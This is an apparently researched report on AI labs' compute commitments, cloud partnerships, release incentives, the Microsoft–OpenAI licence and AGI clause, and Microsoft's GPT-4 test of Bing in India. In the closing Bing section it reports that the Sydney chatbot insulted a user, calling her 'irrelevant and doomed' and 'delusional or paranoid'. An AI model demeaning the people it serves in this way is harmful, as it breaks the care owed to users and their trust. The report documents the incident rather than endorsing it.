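- In May, Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) relayed a report of $200 billion over five years for Google alone. Anthropic's October filing put the Google minimum at $114.5 billion over about seven years, and the company raised it to $121.3 billion a week later. Nobody has shown that the May figure covered the same agreements.
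- Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion, from the October filing, includes $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity due between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its table of obligations, since the amount depends on delivery and price.
- Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with leased chips.

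Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in commitments in its latest amendment, filed on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It repeated that figure in its final prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The total covers purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing and related infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

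Anthropic may never have to pay some of the total. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in the November 2 amendment, about $213.8 billion of the total, then $895.4 billion, either depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or buildings, or came under contracts with termination rights. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion by September 2027, so nearly all of the first year's bill is firm.

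OpenAI has made similarly large commitments, but fewer of their terms are public. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI's AWS contract was initially worth $38 billion, and the two companies added $100 billion over eight years when Amazon invested in OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI also committed to using about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

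Together these come to $388 billion, compared with Anthropic's $276.2 billion in minimums. The comparison is loose because the announcements did not disclose OpenAI's cancellation rights or what it would owe if it used less. OpenAI and Microsoft also renegotiated their contract in April 2026 and may have changed the Azure commitment.

### The hold-up problem

A long contract protects a lab from price rises while it lasts. The lab is more exposed when the contract ends, or when it needs something the contract does not cover, because by then it has built its systems around the supplier. Economists call this the hold-up problem. One party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other then demands better terms, knowing that leaving would be expensive. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described the problem in an influential 1978 account.

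A hypothetical lab pays $1 billion a month for computing. Moving to another supplier would cost it $3 billion in engineers' time, lost sales and a period of paying for two sets of machines. On a two-year renewal, its current supplier could therefore charge up to $125 million a month more than a rival before moving became cheaper. Instead of a higher price, the supplier could ask for a larger minimum spending commitment or earlier access to the lab's next model.

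Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU chips make it harder for a lab to change clouds. Every large cloud company rents out Nvidia's graphics processors, so a lab that uses those can switch without rewriting most of its software. Trainium and TPUs each need their own compiler, the program that turns a model's calculations into instructions for a chip. Engineers also rewrite the most heavily used routines to suit each chip's memory, then have to check that the model's answers are still as good.

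That checking can fail. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of faults that had recently made Claude worse for some users. One was a wrong setting on its TPU servers, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Another involved a bug in the TPU compiler. Anthropic had years of experience with these chips, so a lab moving in a hurry could run into worse problems.

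Anthropic limits the problem by running its models on four families of chips. It has also ordered its TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 from several providers, including Google, so using Google's chips no longer requires using Google's data centres. Both precautions work only if the alternative suppliers have spare capacity. In a shortage, a lab whose software runs well on another company's chips may still find none to rent.

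Owning shares in a lab gives a supplier a limited incentive not to overcharge it. Google owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, so if it charged Anthropic an extra $1 billion, it would lose only about $140 million of that through its stake. The stake is a better deterrent against actions that destroy value, such as leaving Anthropic without chips at a launch. Google would lose money overall from such an action if Anthropic lost more than about seven times what Google gained.

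Amazon has even more to lose. It valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. A 1% fall in that value would cost Amazon about $2.4 billion, more than a fifth of the average minimum Anthropic must spend with it each year. A dispute that damaged Anthropic's business would probably cost Amazon far more than it could recover by raising the price of computing.

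### Whether a large bill hurries a release

It is easy to assume that a company with bills like these must rush its models out. But Anthropic owes its suppliers the same minimum whether it launches a model in March or in June. Let S be what the lab earns from its existing models over those months, N what the new model would add, and B the bill:

profit if it launches in March = S + N − B

profit if it waits until June = S − B

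gain from launching in March = N

The bill, B, appears in the first two lines but not the third. Doubling B would make the company poorer either way without changing what it gains by launching early. The bill affects the decision only if it changes N, or if the company might be unable to pay.

#### When cash runs short

A lab that cannot pay its suppliers may lose its computing capacity and perhaps the whole business. It therefore has reason to value revenue that arrives before a bill is due far more than revenue that arrives three months later, and to launch a model it would otherwise have kept testing.

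Anthropic was not near that point in late 2026. The $70.7 billion due for computing in twelve months is about $5.9 billion a month, and third-quarter revenue was slightly less, at $17.0 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. But Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover 22 months of these payments with no revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that it still had most of the roughly $141 billion it had ever raised. Its listing and the private sale in November then nearly doubled its reserves.

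A year without sales growth would use up less than a fifth of Anthropic's September reserves. In the third quarter, its operating costs, excluding computing and a non-cash charge for matching donations, were about $1.9 billion a month. If sales and those costs stayed level while the computing bill rose as planned, the company would run short by about $2.1 billion a month, or roughly $25 billion a year.

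The monthly commitments rise after the first year. Of the $451.6 billion expected by the end of 2030, $70.7 billion falls in the first year, leaving about $381 billion over the next 39 months, or nearly $10 billion a month. Sales at the third-quarter rate would cover less than 60% of that. In the prospectus passage that Kahn quotes, Anthropic wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

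Anthropic's customers have not made commitments that match its fixed computing payments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little notice. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, while its computing bill for a single year was several times that. If customers left for a competitor's better model, the obvious response would be to release a new one, and the fixed payments would leave Anthropic less time to test it.

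Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this risk at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. The company has to order capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and cannot pay for the capacity if it orders too much. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. If it has kept to that, a cash crisis is unlikely but still a real possibility.

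OpenAI was losing money in 2026 and probably has less room, but outsiders cannot tell how much less without knowing its cancellation terms and payment dates.

#### When capacity would otherwise stand idle

Prepaid capacity can also raise N, the gain from the new model. Suppose a model would bring in $500 million a month and need $200 million worth of computing to serve. A lab that pays only for the computing it uses gains $300 million for each month it brings the launch forward. A lab with enough idle prepaid machines gains the full $500 million because it has already paid for them, so each month of delay costs it two thirds more than it costs the first lab.

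Anthropic was in the opposite position in the third quarter of 2026. It was already buying $5.0 billion of short-term compute, so serving a popular new model would have meant buying even more at the higher price. If short-term compute cost 50% more, serving the model in the example would cost $300 million a month, and the gain from launching a month earlier would fall to $200 million.

A lab can also use spare machines for training or safety tests. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and considerably more on computing for research. Its researchers could presumably have used much of any surplus, so the spending minimums gave Anthropic little reason to rush a model's release in 2026. The minimums could give it a stronger reason if demand slowed while new data centres kept opening on schedule.

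### Who gets the chips in a shortage

When chips are scarce, contracts only partly determine who gets them. A supplier that fails to deliver promised capacity on time is in breach, but it can usually choose who gets the capacity it hasn't promised. The remedy for late delivery may also be of little use. If Microsoft delivers late, Anthropic can cancel the missing tranche and spend the money elsewhere, but that doesn't help much if it has finished a model and lacks the capacity to run it.

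Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might serve their own AI products first. In November it added that if suppliers that rely on borrowed money could no longer get financing, contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" (quoted by Cape Fear Advisors). One contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, accounts for $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitments and ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

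The warning that suppliers may serve themselves first describes something Microsoft has already done. In January 2026 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that new chips went first to Microsoft's own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and to its research teams, with the rest going to Azure's customers. Azure had grown by 39%, and she said growth would have exceeded 40% if Azure had received all the chips added in the previous two quarters.

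Hood was speaking about Azure customers in general and did not say that OpenAI had received less than Microsoft owed it. Copilot also relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so some of the chips Microsoft kept for itself were running them. Still, Microsoft had publicly described the order of priority that Anthropic would later warn about.

Some OpenAI staff had complained about supply before then. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that they thought Microsoft was not providing enough computing power, and that they said Microsoft would be to blame if a competitor reached human-level AI first. Because these complaints were anonymous and came from one side of a negotiation, they are poor evidence about Microsoft's reasons, though they are decent evidence that OpenAI felt constrained.

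In late October 2026, Microsoft told investors that some of the graphics processors it rents from other companies were still arriving later than planned, according to Sean. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft began the following month. It is not publicly known whether any of the late chips were meant for Anthropic.

To fill such gaps, Anthropic has turned to SpaceX, which has a competing AI business. In May SpaceX expected Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the two had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, more than the average minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

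After the initial periods of the SpaceX agreements end, in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can then drop this expensive capacity once cheaper machines arrive, but SpaceX can also withdraw it. Three months is a short time to replace that much computing capacity, so notice from SpaceX shortly before a launch could force Anthropic to delay the model or offer it to fewer people. Anthropic's contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Google are harder for it to leave, but they also commit the suppliers for years.

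### When a shortage narrows a release

A shortage of graphics processors limited who could use GPT-4.5 when OpenAI launched it in February 2025. OpenAI first offered the model to developers and to subscribers paying $200 a month. Altman wrote on X that the company had wanted to include its $20 subscribers at the same time but had run out of processors. He said it would add tens of thousands of them the following week and then extend the release. The $20 subscribers began to get access about a week after the launch.

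A few weeks later, a new image generator in ChatGPT was so popular that OpenAI limited its use and postponed its release to free users. Altman warned users to expect delays to other releases while the company dealt with its lack of capacity.

He blamed the GPT-4.5 shortage on growth that was hard to predict, and did not accuse Microsoft or any other supplier of holding chips back. A supplier also had little to gain from such a short delay. The episode shows how much a launch can depend on chip deliveries. If tens of thousands of processors had arrived a week sooner, the model would apparently have had a wider release on the first day. A partner that controlled such a delivery could have changed the launch without commenting on the model.

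Neither Anthropic's prospectus nor these accounts of OpenAI's shortages describe a partner withholding capacity to influence a release. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an outsider would struggle to tell deliberate withholding from an ordinary delay. Data centres run late for many reasons, including power connections, chip supply and finance. Proving that a supplier had deliberately held chips back would require the promised and actual delivery dates, and a record of where the chips went instead.

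## Licences, revenue shares and the AGI clause

A compute contract lets a hyperscaler run a lab's models on its machines, but the hyperscaler needs a licence to use them for its own purposes. Microsoft has held a licence to OpenAI's technology since 2019, and the current one runs through 2032.

### What a partner can do with a licensed model

A partner that can build a lab's model into its own products decides when those products launch and who can use them, and sets many of their safeguards. In February 2023, Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before OpenAI announced the model. A lab that wants to keep such a model from the public has to persuade its partner to wait too, unless their contract lets the lab require it.

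The partner may also resell the model to its cloud customers. This brings in sales but makes the model harder to withdraw, because those customers will have built software around it.

Early access lets a partner plan a product around a model that the lab has not yet decided to release. If a late safety test finds a problem, the partner may already have committed engineers and a launch date, so a delay would do more damage than if only the lab were affected. But early access can also improve safety, because the partner's testers may find faults that the lab's staff missed.

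Some licences let the partner keep the technology if the relationship breaks down. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft's customers did not need to worry even if OpenAI disappeared, because Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work.

The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported in October 2024 that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had complained angrily to an OpenAI employee that OpenAI was too slow to hand over new technology. If the account is right, OpenAI could at least delay delivery, even when Microsoft had a legal right to a model.

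### From GPT-3 to the October 2025 agreement

In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. OpenAI had chosen not to publish GPT-3 and instead offered outsiders an application programming interface (API) that let their software send the model text and receive an answer. OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. Microsoft was the only outsider that could work with the model itself. Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed "like the opposite of open". The next month, Microsoft executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI, according to meeting notes that GeekWire found cited in a court order.

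In January 2025 Microsoft said that its access to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), the revenue shares and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API would all continue through 2030. Later that year OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, and the companies signed a new agreement in October. OpenAI (2025) announced these terms:

- Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after OpenAI reaches AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Consumer hardware is excluded.
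- Microsoft can use OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models, through 2030 or until an independent panel confirms AGI, whichever comes first.
- Microsoft's IP rights and Azure's right to host the API stay exclusive until AGI.
- OpenAI can develop products with other companies, but only Azure can host those that customers reach through an API. OpenAI can sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud.
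- OpenAI will buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal over new computing business.
- Microsoft can pursue AGI alone or with others. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone declares AGI, there are limits on how much computing it can use, set well above what the leading models of the time needed.

The research term matters most for withheld models, because OpenAI's definition of research includes models meant only for internal use. Until 2030 or a confirmed AGI, OpenAI apparently could not keep a model from Microsoft just by never launching it. How much Microsoft would receive is unclear, because OpenAI also said that model weights, the numbers that training produces, generally don't count as research and are covered by Microsoft's other rights.

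OpenAI also announced that it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". Anyone can download the weights of such a model and run it without paying OpenAI or Microsoft. The word "now" implies that the earlier contract had restricted these releases, but OpenAI had published two open-weight models that August, so either Microsoft had agreed to them or the restriction was looser than the announcement suggests. The criteria, which are not public, might protect Microsoft's sales by keeping the best models closed, or they might concern safety. The announcement is the clearest public sign that a contract with a partner governed whether OpenAI could release a certain kind of model.

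### What changed in 2026

When Amazon and OpenAI announced their partnership in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their own terms had not changed. Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which retain nothing between requests. Amazon and OpenAI were building a "stateful" service, which keeps track of earlier work, so OpenAI could argue that the service fell outside Microsoft's exclusive rights. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analysis firm, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue.

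OpenAI was also losing customers because of the restriction. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's ability to reach businesses on the clouds they already used, index.vn reported.

On April 27, the companies announced their only publicly known amendment of the year. It ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

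| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2030, excluding AGI | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | Yes | Until AGI | No |
| Access to internal-only models | Not public | Through 2030 or until the panel confirms AGI | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue, until AGI | Same rate, until the panel confirms AGI | Same rate through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of AGI |
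| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its sales of OpenAI's products | A share of its sales | None |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API on Azure only | API mainly on Azure, other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but Azure first |

The term in the last row could affect a launch date. OpenAI and Microsoft announced one exception to the Azure-first rule, for products with requirements that Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support". Read literally, the exception applies only if Azure lacks something a product needs and Microsoft declines to add it. Some coverage, including index.vn's, replaced "and" with "or", which would make the exception much wider.

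Suppose OpenAI has a model ready on June 1, and Microsoft wants to support it but needs until June 15. On a strict reading of the public terms, Amazon's customers would have to wait two weeks for it. The terms set no deadline for Microsoft. They also set no minimum head start, so OpenAI might satisfy them by launching on Azure a minute before AWS.

### What a revenue share does to the incentives

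OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and the April amendment left that rate unchanged, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). GeekWire reported in February that this includes revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so Microsoft earns money when Amazon sells an OpenAI product.

Because Microsoft's share comes out of OpenAI's sales and not its profit, the two companies can disagree about when to release a model. Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a month and cost $85 million to run on Azure. OpenAI would pay Microsoft $20 million, leaving it with a $5 million loss. Microsoft would gain the $20 million, plus any profit on the computing. Microsoft would want the model released, while OpenAI would have a reason to wait until it was cheaper to run.

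Microsoft and OpenAI capped OpenAI's revenue-share payments but did not publish the amount. *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (Palyekar, 2026) attributes the $38 billion figure to a person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify it. The Information reported that OpenAI might have paid as much as $135 billion through 2030 without a cap, and put the saving at $97 billion.

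At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would pay $135 billion on $675 billion of revenue, but it would reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue. That would take just under four years at $50 billion a year, or just under two at $100 billion. Which payments count towards the cap is not public, so the actual date could be earlier.

If OpenAI will reach the cap before the end of 2030 anyway, an early launch no longer increases the total it pays Microsoft and only brings some of the payment forward. In the example above, Microsoft would receive its $20 million sooner and earn interest on it, perhaps $1 million over a year. The revenue share now gives Microsoft very little reason to care whether a model comes out in June or September, unless OpenAI's sales fall far short of the projection.

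Microsoft still has other reasons to care about OpenAI's releases. It rents OpenAI most of its servers and owns part of the company. It also now keeps all the revenue from reselling OpenAI's models on Azure instead of passing some on, so it gains more than before from getting each new model onto Azure quickly. In its *Form 10-K* (2026), Microsoft reported $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI for the year to June, an average of about $6 billion a quarter. According to Bishop, revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion the next quarter, more than Microsoft earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. The annual figure combines computing bills with revenue-share payments, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from each.

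In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft aimed for a $92 billion return on its OpenAI investments, about seven times the roughly $13 billion it had committed. The figure came out in court during Musk's trial against the two companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). By October 2025, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion on paper, well above the target. The target is good evidence that Microsoft expected OpenAI to become a very large business, but weak evidence about the timing of any launch, because an investor hoping for that return over many years could lose far more from one disastrous release than from a few months' delay.

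### The AGI clause as a safeguard

Under the original AGI clause, Microsoft's licence covered what OpenAI built on the way to AGI, but not AGI itself. In its public account of its structure, OpenAI said that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that the exclusion also applied to its other commercial terms with Microsoft.

The AGI clause was meant to address a possible conflict between a commercial partner's interests and OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. If OpenAI's board thought a system was too powerful to sell, it could declare the system AGI and withhold it from Microsoft, which had the strongest financial reason to sell it. Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier models.

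This depended on what counted as AGI. OpenAI's charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Fortune (2025) gave a similar public definition. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired reported in June 2025 that this test dated from 2023 and that Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could say it had met it. If both accounts are right, the board could decide alone that OpenAI had met the charter's definition, but it needed Microsoft's agreement on the financial test.

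The $100 billion is close to Microsoft's $92 billion target, which would make sense if Microsoft wanted to secure its return before losing access to the technology. However, no published document shows that this was the reason.

Neither definition measures danger. If an AI system were very good at finding weaknesses in banks' software but could not do most people's jobs, the clause would give OpenAI no grounds for keeping it from Microsoft. The board also could not use the clause to hold back one worrying model for six months of tests without claiming that OpenAI had reached AGI, which would upend the whole partnership and probably lead to a lawsuit. So even before 2025 the clause was a poor tool for ordinary release decisions, and it was useful as a safeguard only in an extreme case that had not yet arisen.

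### The AGI clause as a bargaining tool

The clause could still matter in negotiations even if no one invoked it. If OpenAI had declared AGI, Microsoft would have lost its access to OpenAI's newest technology, its exclusive rights and its revenue share. The revenue share alone might have been worth up to $135 billion through 2030, based on The Information's projection. Fortune reported that observers saw OpenAI's power to declare AGI as possible leverage over Microsoft, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early. AGI became a central dispute in the talks over the new contract.

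OpenAI's threat to declare AGI could work only if Microsoft believed it. Declaring AGI on thin evidence would have been reckless, because OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing and needed its consent to restructure. But Microsoft could not rule it out, and the potential loss was large enough that even a small risk was worth paying to remove. If Microsoft had put the chance of a declaration at 5% and the loss at $100 billion, it should have been willing to give up about $5 billion of value elsewhere in the contract to eliminate that risk.

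#### Why the 2025 agreement weakened it

Press coverage of the October 2025 agreement focused on the panel. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* called it crucial that OpenAI's board would no longer make the decision alone. The change made the clause harder to use, because the board would have to convince outside experts, and Microsoft would keep its rights in the meantime.

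The extension of Microsoft's licence mattered more, though, for OpenAI's ability to withhold models. Under the old terms, a successful AGI declaration denied Microsoft access to the new system. The extended licence let Microsoft use OpenAI's models through 2032, even after the panel had confirmed AGI. The only announced limit was "appropriate safety guardrails", and neither company has published what those are or who decides whether they are adequate.

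There is a reasonable case for the change. A company that stands to gain many billions of dollars from declaring AGI is a bad judge of whether the declaration is true. Independent experts might make an announcement of AGI more believable, and OpenAI would have less reason to exaggerate what its models can do if it gained less from the announcement. These reasons support having a panel, but they do not explain why Microsoft should receive the models after the panel has agreed that they are AGI.

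Once the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft's research rights would end, and it would apparently lose its claim to models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI might then be able to withhold a model from Microsoft but, as far as the public terms show, only if it also withheld the model from every other customer.

The April 2026 amendment removed most of the AGI clause's remaining value as a bargaining tool. Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive, so declaring AGI could not end its exclusivity, and OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The research rights and computing limits may still depend on AGI, but the companies did not mention either in April. Microsoft has meanwhile used its freedom to build competing systems. It released more of its own models in November, according to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic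 AI* (Dotson, 2026). With good models of its own, Microsoft would lose less if OpenAI held a model back.

### Amazon's rights over Frontier

Amazon's rights are narrower than Microsoft's. Under the February 2026 partnership, AWS became the only outside cloud company that can distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents that carry out tasks across a business's systems. OpenAI can still sell Frontier directly. Amazon can also adapt OpenAI's models for its own customer-facing applications, but OpenAI did not announce a long-term licence to all its models and products like the one Microsoft has.

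In February, Frontier still ran on Azure, so when Amazon sold it to a customer, Microsoft could earn hosting fees and 20% of OpenAI's revenue from the sale. Both hyperscalers therefore had an interest in Frontier's success, even though they were competing for customers.

Amazon's exclusivity restricts where customers can buy Frontier. It has no stated effect on when OpenAI updates the product, but it could affect releases indirectly. If OpenAI wanted to offer a new agent feature through Google Cloud, it might have to leave the feature out of Frontier or sell it as a separate product. The companies have not explained publicly how Amazon's exclusive rights fit with the later promise that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure. Hosting Frontier on Azure might satisfy Microsoft's term, while selling it through AWS might satisfy Amazon's.

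### Claude in three cloud marketplaces

Judging by OpenAI's public terms, Anthropic appears to depend on its partners for sales more than OpenAI does. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, or about $7.8 billion based on the total revenue that EconoTimes reported. Anthropic pays a fee on these sales that works much like a revenue share, since the cloud company earns more when Claude sells more.

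Anthropic could bear the cost of a slow marketplace launch. If a new model raised marketplace sales by 10%, a month's delay on all three clouds would cost Anthropic about $130 million, or roughly 5% of its average monthly revenue in that period. A delay on one cloud would cost less, and some customers would buy directly from Anthropic or switch to another cloud. The hyperscaler behind the delay would lose its fee on those sales and might lose the customers, so each hyperscaler has a good reason to have new Claude models ready on time, even though all three sell competing models.

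Microsoft's licence from OpenAI lets it keep OpenAI's models, but no public document gives Amazon, Google or Microsoft a similar right to keep Claude. The difference could matter if a lab had to withdraw a dangerous model. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, but it is not clear that OpenAI could do the same with a model that Microsoft had already built into its own products.

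### Whether partners must get a model on the same day

No public term in these deals requires a lab to release a model on a partner's platform on the same day as elsewhere. Microsoft's right to have OpenAI's products first comes closest, but it covers only the order of release. Microsoft also cannot use it to make OpenAI launch a product, since OpenAI can comply by withholding the product from every platform.

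Amazon has at times offered Claude features before other clouds. In November 2024 it announced that AWS customers would get early access to fine-tuning for new Claude models, which lets them train a model further on their own data. That gave Amazon something to advertise without delaying the models on other clouds.

Anthropic has often released new Claude models on its own platform and its partners' clouds on the same day. A contract term may require this, but outsiders cannot check because Anthropic redacted parts of the agreements it filed. Anthropic would probably do it anyway, since it makes nearly half its sales through cloud marketplaces. The drawback is that the launch date depends on engineers at several companies being ready at once, and Anthropic has to tell all of them about the model before it tells the public.

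## When the partner releases the model first: Bing and GPT-4

OpenAI gave Microsoft an early version of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, more than six months before releasing the model itself. Microsoft, which had a licence to use the model, soon began building it into a new version of its search engine, Bing. It tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the approval of the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, then launched a GPT-4 chatbot to a far larger audience while OpenAI was still preparing its own release. This is the clearest public case of a partner's product schedule getting ahead of a safety process that the partner helped design.

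### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the procedures for their Deployment Safety Board in 2021, when no law required its reviews. In October 2023, Microsoft described the board to the UK government, which had asked about the company's safety policies before an AI safety summit (Microsoft, 2023). The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment presumably includes using a model inside another product, such as a search engine. On that reading, Microsoft needed a review before it put GPT-4 into Bing, even if OpenAI had not yet released the model.

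Staff at both companies prepared documents for each review, describing how they had looked for risks, measured them and tried to reduce them, sometimes with the help of outside testers. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft then did its own safety review of the finished product.

It makes sense to review the product as well as the model, because a chatbot's behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions, the search results it reads and the length of the conversation, and nobody can test all of that until the product exists. But OpenAI apparently had a formal say only over the model, and Microsoft alone judged whether Bing was ready.

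Microsoft told the UK government that the joint board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft did not mention in its description of the board that people in India had used GPT-4 before that review. It also did not explain there who sat on the board, or what would happen if one company went ahead without the board's approval.

### The test in India

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a Bing user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude chatbot. The chatbot, which Microsoft had code-named Sydney, had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed". When she suggested sharing screenshots, it replied that she was "either delusional or paranoid", according to Fortune (2023). Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* recounts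 that the customer service representative on the forum asked whether the complaint was about Bing. The programmer Willison drew attention to the thread in February 2023, in *Items tagged bing*.

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for web services, later wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Companies often defend public tests by saying that users find faults professional testers miss. Users in India did find faults in Sydney, but Parakhin did not hear about them.

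People at Microsoft and OpenAI have since given conflicting accounts of what was running in India and who had agreed to it. A Microsoft spokesperson gave Semafor a statement in February 2023. In June 2024, the New York Times interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who had helped organise an open letter from AI company employees, and included a denial from another Microsoft spokesperson, Frank Shaw.

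In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises its findings on the GPT-4 test in India. In May, Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony.

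| Account | Model used in India | The safety board's part | OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2023 | "Earlier models", in tests that began in late 2020 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | An unreleased version of GPT-4, as some OpenAI staff believed | Had not approved the test, and learned of it from reports of strange behaviour | Not described separately from the board's |
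| Shaw for Microsoft, June 2024 | No OpenAI model | A predecessor to the board approved the later release, in early 2023 | None in the test |
| The New Yorker, April 2026 | GPT-4 | Microsoft went ahead without clearance | Had advised against the test |
| Campbell, May 2026 | A version of GPT-4 | Had not yet evaluated the model | Not reported |

#### What Microsoft was testing

Microsoft eventually confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India. It did so after the New Yorker's article appeared, according to Madhyamam. Campbell's sworn testimony is consistent with Microsoft's confirmation, so there is little doubt that the testing took place.

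It is less certain that GPT-4 wrote the replies in the November complaint. Microsoft had been testing chat features in India since 2020, and it may have changed models during a long test or run several at once. That might explain how its spokespeople gave incomplete or wrong answers without meaning to mislead anyone. Still, Shaw contradicted a named whistleblower, and Microsoft could find out which model it had used much more easily than Kokotajlo could.

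Microsoft's denial damaged Kokotajlo's case at the time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the Bing test was his only specific complaint in the New York Times article, and that Microsoft said it had not happened. The central part of that complaint turned out to be correct.

Shaw's reference to a predecessor of the safety board is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement to the UK government that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. Both could be true if the companies agreed on a procedure in 2021 and gave the board its name and final form later. In that case, the rules in force in November 2022 may have been looser than Microsoft's 2023 description suggests, and some people at Microsoft may have believed that a limited test didn't need approval.

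#### Who knew, and whether OpenAI had objected

If OpenAI advised against the test, somebody there must have known about it before it began. Yet Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership was not told at the time, and Kokotajlo said the safety board found out only after Bing had started behaving strangely. Perhaps some OpenAI staff discussed the plan with Microsoft and objected, but neither the safety board nor the company's directors heard that Microsoft had gone ahead. Or the advice may have concerned Bing's wider launch in February 2023, which OpenAI separately warned about, and people later confused the two. The specific warning about India is the least well-supported part of the story, because only the New Yorker reports it.

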